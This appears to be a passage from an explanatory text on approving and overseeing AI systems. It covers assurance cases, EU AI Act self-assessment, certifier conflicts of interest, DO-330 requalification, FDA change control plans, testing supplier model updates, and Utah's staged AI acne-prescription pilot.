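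An assessor who scores each step and takes an average could easily miss this. If she is 99 per cent confident in four of the steps and 60 per cent confident in the third, the average is 91 per cent. But the argument needs all five steps, so her confidence in it can't exceed 60 per cent, and it could be as low as 56 per cent if no more than one step can be wrong. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) warns against this kind of averaging because strong evidence on one point can hide a serious weakness on another.

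They discuss AI systems that make claims about people. In their main example, an employer's model accurately predicts how long employees stay, and managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The model's accuracy supports the forecast, but the judgement of character needs separate evidence, as does any claim that rejecting low scorers would improve recruitment. The same problem arises if employees treat the deviation drafter's "minor" classification as a finding that a batch is safe, because the factory tested only whether the drafter's classifications matched the experts'.

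Mukundan and colleagues also say what should happen when an assessor finds a claim weak. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the developer must reformulate or withdraw it. If the evidence is insufficient, the developer can collect more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the developer must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions. For the vial classifier, the sensible decision is a narrower approval that lets it take over the inspection for cracks, fibres and seals, while people keep inspecting for particles until the factory has collected more natural examples.

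Mukundan and colleagues want evidence standards fixed before testing "where feasible", so that a factory that sees a poor result for particles can't then decide that particles matter less than it thought. The qualification "where feasible" is reasonable for generated text, since testers may notice a new kind of error only after reading some drafts. They can then write a new criterion, but they should apply it to records nobody has used yet. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal still needs testing. They don't yet know whether two assessors given the same evidence would reach the same decision.

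An assurance case can also fail because its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The Ministry of Defence's independent adviser also failed to catch the errors.

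### Who checks the case

Under the EU AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, assess their own compliance. The provider checks its quality management system and technical file against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, and no outsider has to read the file before the first sale. For biometric systems, an accredited body must do the assessment unless the provider has followed harmonised standards. AI built into a product goes through the assessment required by that product's own law, so many medical devices still need an outside certifier.

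Critics object that much of the Act therefore relies on self-assessment. The provider chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can sell the system only if the answer is yes. Authorities may not find out about errors later either, because an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system may never learn enough to complain.

Lawmakers limited outside assessment for an initial phase because, according to the Act's recitals, professional certifiers know product safety but have little experience with AI in areas such as hiring. Supporters of this limit add that certification takes money and time, which is hardest on small companies, and that a company would have to pay again after each substantial change. The provider also knows the system best. Authorities can still demand the file later, and a provider that breaks its duties risks a fine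 of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Cost is a good reason not to send every system to a certifier. The argument about expertise is weaker, because a provider may also lack qualified assessors and can still sign the declaration. Mukundan and colleagues suggest independent assessment where the consequences are severe, where people dispute the assumptions, or where the institution's incentives make credible internal review unlikely. By that test, some hiring and credit systems would need an outside assessor, though the Act doesn't require one.

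Accredited bodies have a conflict of interest because the developer chooses and pays them. They also depend on what the developer lets them see. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, an accredited German body, certified its quality system. The company knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence.

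A public regulator has legal powers and doesn't compete for customers, but it is usually understaffed, as with the FAA's 45 people overseeing Boeing's unit of 1,500. Medicines inspectors typically visit a factory every few years, so the classifier might have already classified millions of vials before an inspector first reads its file.

Banks use validators who work for the bank but not for the team that built the model. They can examine data and code that an outsider might never see, and return every month. In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve asked for "effective challenge" and recognised that validators need competence, the right incentives and enough influence to get a model changed. A validator whose bonus depends on launching new products lacks the right incentives, despite having access. The drug factory could use a similar arrangement by asking quality staff from another site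 to challenge the weakest step of the case. Those staff would also need authority to delay the launch.

### What ends an approval

Approval covers a particular version in a particular setting. The evidence behind it can stop applying if somebody changes the model or the setting, or if the data drift while everything else stays the same.

Aviation has explicit rules for the first two in DO-330, its standard for software tools. A tool is a program that engineers use to build or check airborne software, such as one that records which lines of code the tests have run. If engineers rely on its output without checking it, they must first *qualify* the tool by showing that it does that job dependably. Zietsman describes three cases in which an applicant wants to use a qualified tool again:

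- *Nothing has changed.* The applicant can reuse the tool without requalifying it if the version, the operating requirements, the required level of qualification, the supporting records and the environment are all identical.
- *Only the environment has changed.* The applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's operating requirements still apply. Without that evidence, the qualification lapses.
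- *The tool has changed.* The applicant must requalify it, after an impact analysis that identifies which earlier evidence still holds.

A change matters, however small it looks, if it affects the connection between the tool's output and the objective it supports. Changing the colour of a button on the vial classifier's screen doesn't affect that connection, but changing how the software rounds pixel values when it shrinks a photograph might, because every verdict depends on those values.

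Moving version 3.2 to a second filling line would be a change of environment. The factory would have to show that the cameras, lamps and vials are equivalent, and even a window on the other side of the line could change the lighting enough to undermine that claim. Retraining the model falls under the third rule, but an impact analysis saves less work than it does for conventional code, because retraining can change a network's behaviour on any picture. The factory can keep its evidence about the cameras but has to repeat the test on defective vials.

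Draft Annex 22 would require the factory to place the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under *change control* before use, which includes documenting decisions on retesting. The factory would also need a way to detect unauthorised changes. For a model stored on its own computer, this can be as simple as comparing checksums every morning.

Retesting may limit how often the factory can update the classifier, because new natural examples of a rare defect can take years to collect. The factory could reuse a protected set of old examples for each retest, but this risks gradually fitting the model to them.

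Drift is harder to manage because a lamp ages without anyone submitting a change request. The factory should decide in advance which drift reading will suspend the approval and who has the authority to stop the line. Mukundan and colleagues also recommend that an institution plan how to reconsider decisions it has already made. For the factory, that means inspecting stored vials from every batch since the last good reading, and possibly recalling some of those batches.

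### Approving changes in advance

US law lets the maker of a medical device ask the FDA to approve certain future changes along with the device itself. The maker can submit an optional *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker does not need another submission to release an update that follows it.

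Suppose the FDA has approved software that detects diabetic eye disease in adults from photographs taken with camera A. The plan lets the maker retrain the model and add camera B. For each camera, a new version must detect disease in at least 90 per cent of 500 fresh photographs of diseased eyes. Its specificity must not fall below that of the approved version. Assume every update meets the specificity requirement.

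| Proposed update | Sensitivity | Permitted under the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new photographs from camera A | 94% | Yes |
| Retrain and add camera B | 94% for A, 93% for B | Yes |
| Retrain and add camera B | 95% for A, 86% for B | No, because it fails for camera B |
| Also detect glaucoma | 97% for glaucoma | No, because this is a new intended use |

The glaucoma detector may be excellent, but the FDA has never reviewed this device for detecting glaucoma, so the maker would have to submit that use separately.

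The fixed floor of 90 per cent also prevents a gradual decline. If the plan only required each version to be no more than one percentage point worse than the previous one, ten updates could all pass while sensitivity fell from 94 to 84 per cent. A plan should therefore compare new versions with the one the FDA originally reviewed, or with a fixed standard.

The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This could make adaptive systems easier to approve, provided that the plan includes limits tight enough to test, and not just a statement that the model will improve with experience.

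### Models that a supplier updates

The factory controls the vial classifier's file, but the deviation drafter may run on a supplier's servers, where the supplier can replace the language model overnight. If it did, under an approach like DO-330's, the approval would lapse until the factory had assessed the new version.

A contract can require the supplier to keep a named version available, give several months' notice before withdrawing it, and announce changes to filters and hidden instructions. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires suppliers and providers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A small drug company may have little power to negotiate these terms with a large AI company. Running an open model on its own computers would give the drug company more control, but it would have to maintain the model itself.

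The factory can also test for unannounced changes. Suppose the approved drafter misclassifies 1 per cent of incidents, and the factory keeps several thousand old records whose severity experts have agreed on. Each day, software draws 200 of these records at random, sends them through the drafter and raises an alarm if the drafter misclassifies six or more. An update that increases the error rate to 5 per cent would have a 94 per cent chance of triggering the alarm on the first day. The approved version would trigger a false alarm on 1.6 per cent of days, or about once every two months.

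This daily testing detects only the errors that the factory chose to count. If the update makes classifications more accurate but root-cause explanations less accurate, the tests won't trigger an alarm. A notice from the supplier is more useful, because the factory can hold back the new version until people have read some of the drafts it produces.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions

An authority can also approve a system in stages and reduce supervision as cases accumulate. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system serves only adults and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

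For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample. Some accounts end the second stage at the 500th patient overall, but KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it covers about 500 patients after the first 100.

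The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months but specifies that this "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI, though news reports describe the pilot as approved. Nolla may offer only the services in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. The agreement also provides for state-vetted auditors, and Nolla may give them data without patients' names.

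Those terms bound the system's use quite well. KSL reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Either would be a new use, and a good record with adult acne would be poor evidence for it.

Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published results by early December 2026. Before the launch, Nolla tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, and clinicians agreed with over 96 per cent of its recommendations. If any disagreement counted as an "error" and the rate were 4 per cent, 500 cases in a row without an error would be practically impossible. About 20 disagreements in 500 cases would be normal, and would support an upper limit of just under 6 per cent on the disagreement rate. Doctors often disagree about acne, so most of these disagreements might be harmless.

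The state could instead count only prescriptions that a physician would have stopped as unsafe. If there were none in the first 500 cases, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.6 per cent. At that rate, there would be 60 unsafe prescriptions among 10,000 later patients. The first 100 cases alone would support only a 3 per cent limit. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take nearly 30,000 cases without an unsafe prescription.

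Even the 0.6 per cent limit assumes that later patients resemble the first 500, that physicians notice every unsafe prescription, and that the model stays the same. If Nolla replaced the model after the 300th patient, the remaining 200 cases would support only a weaker limit of 1.5 per cent for the new version. Because some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, the state would learn more from a separate count of pregnant patients than from the overall rate.

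Nolla should also keep the system's original recommendation whenever a physician corrects it. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a trial of clinicians working with an AI supports using the two together, but doesn't show that the AI would do well alone. If the file contains only the prescriptions physicians finally approved, the first stage provides no evidence for starting the second.

Weekly sampling may be slow to show that a system has got worse. If physicians checked 30 prescriptions a week and an update made 2 per cent of them unsafe, they would have a 45 per cent chance of seeing an unsafe one in the first week. That may be tolerable for mild acne, because most mistakes do limited harm before a patient's next weekly check-in, but it would be a poor arrangement for a drug that can cause serious harm after one dose.

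The published stages end after a set number of patients, and neither KSL nor ASCO AI in Oncology mentions a maximum number of errors for moving on. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, describes a wider uncertainty about pass marks. He asked whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said "We don't know the answer".

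Staged approval at least lets an authority hold a system back. In November 2026, another Utah pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals, was still in its first phase, and a practitioner had to authorise every request. In April, the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot because the board thought renewals required a clinician to reassess the patient. Utah can't waive federal law for either company, and the law professor Sara Gerke questions whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. In July, the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's programme.

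Utah is now considering permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the state posted on 24 November. Review would count as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking samples, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician with too many outputs and too little time would not count. Nolla's second and third stages would therefore involve no meaningful review. The company could run them only under a temporary agreement with the state, and that agreement could not waive malpractice liability.
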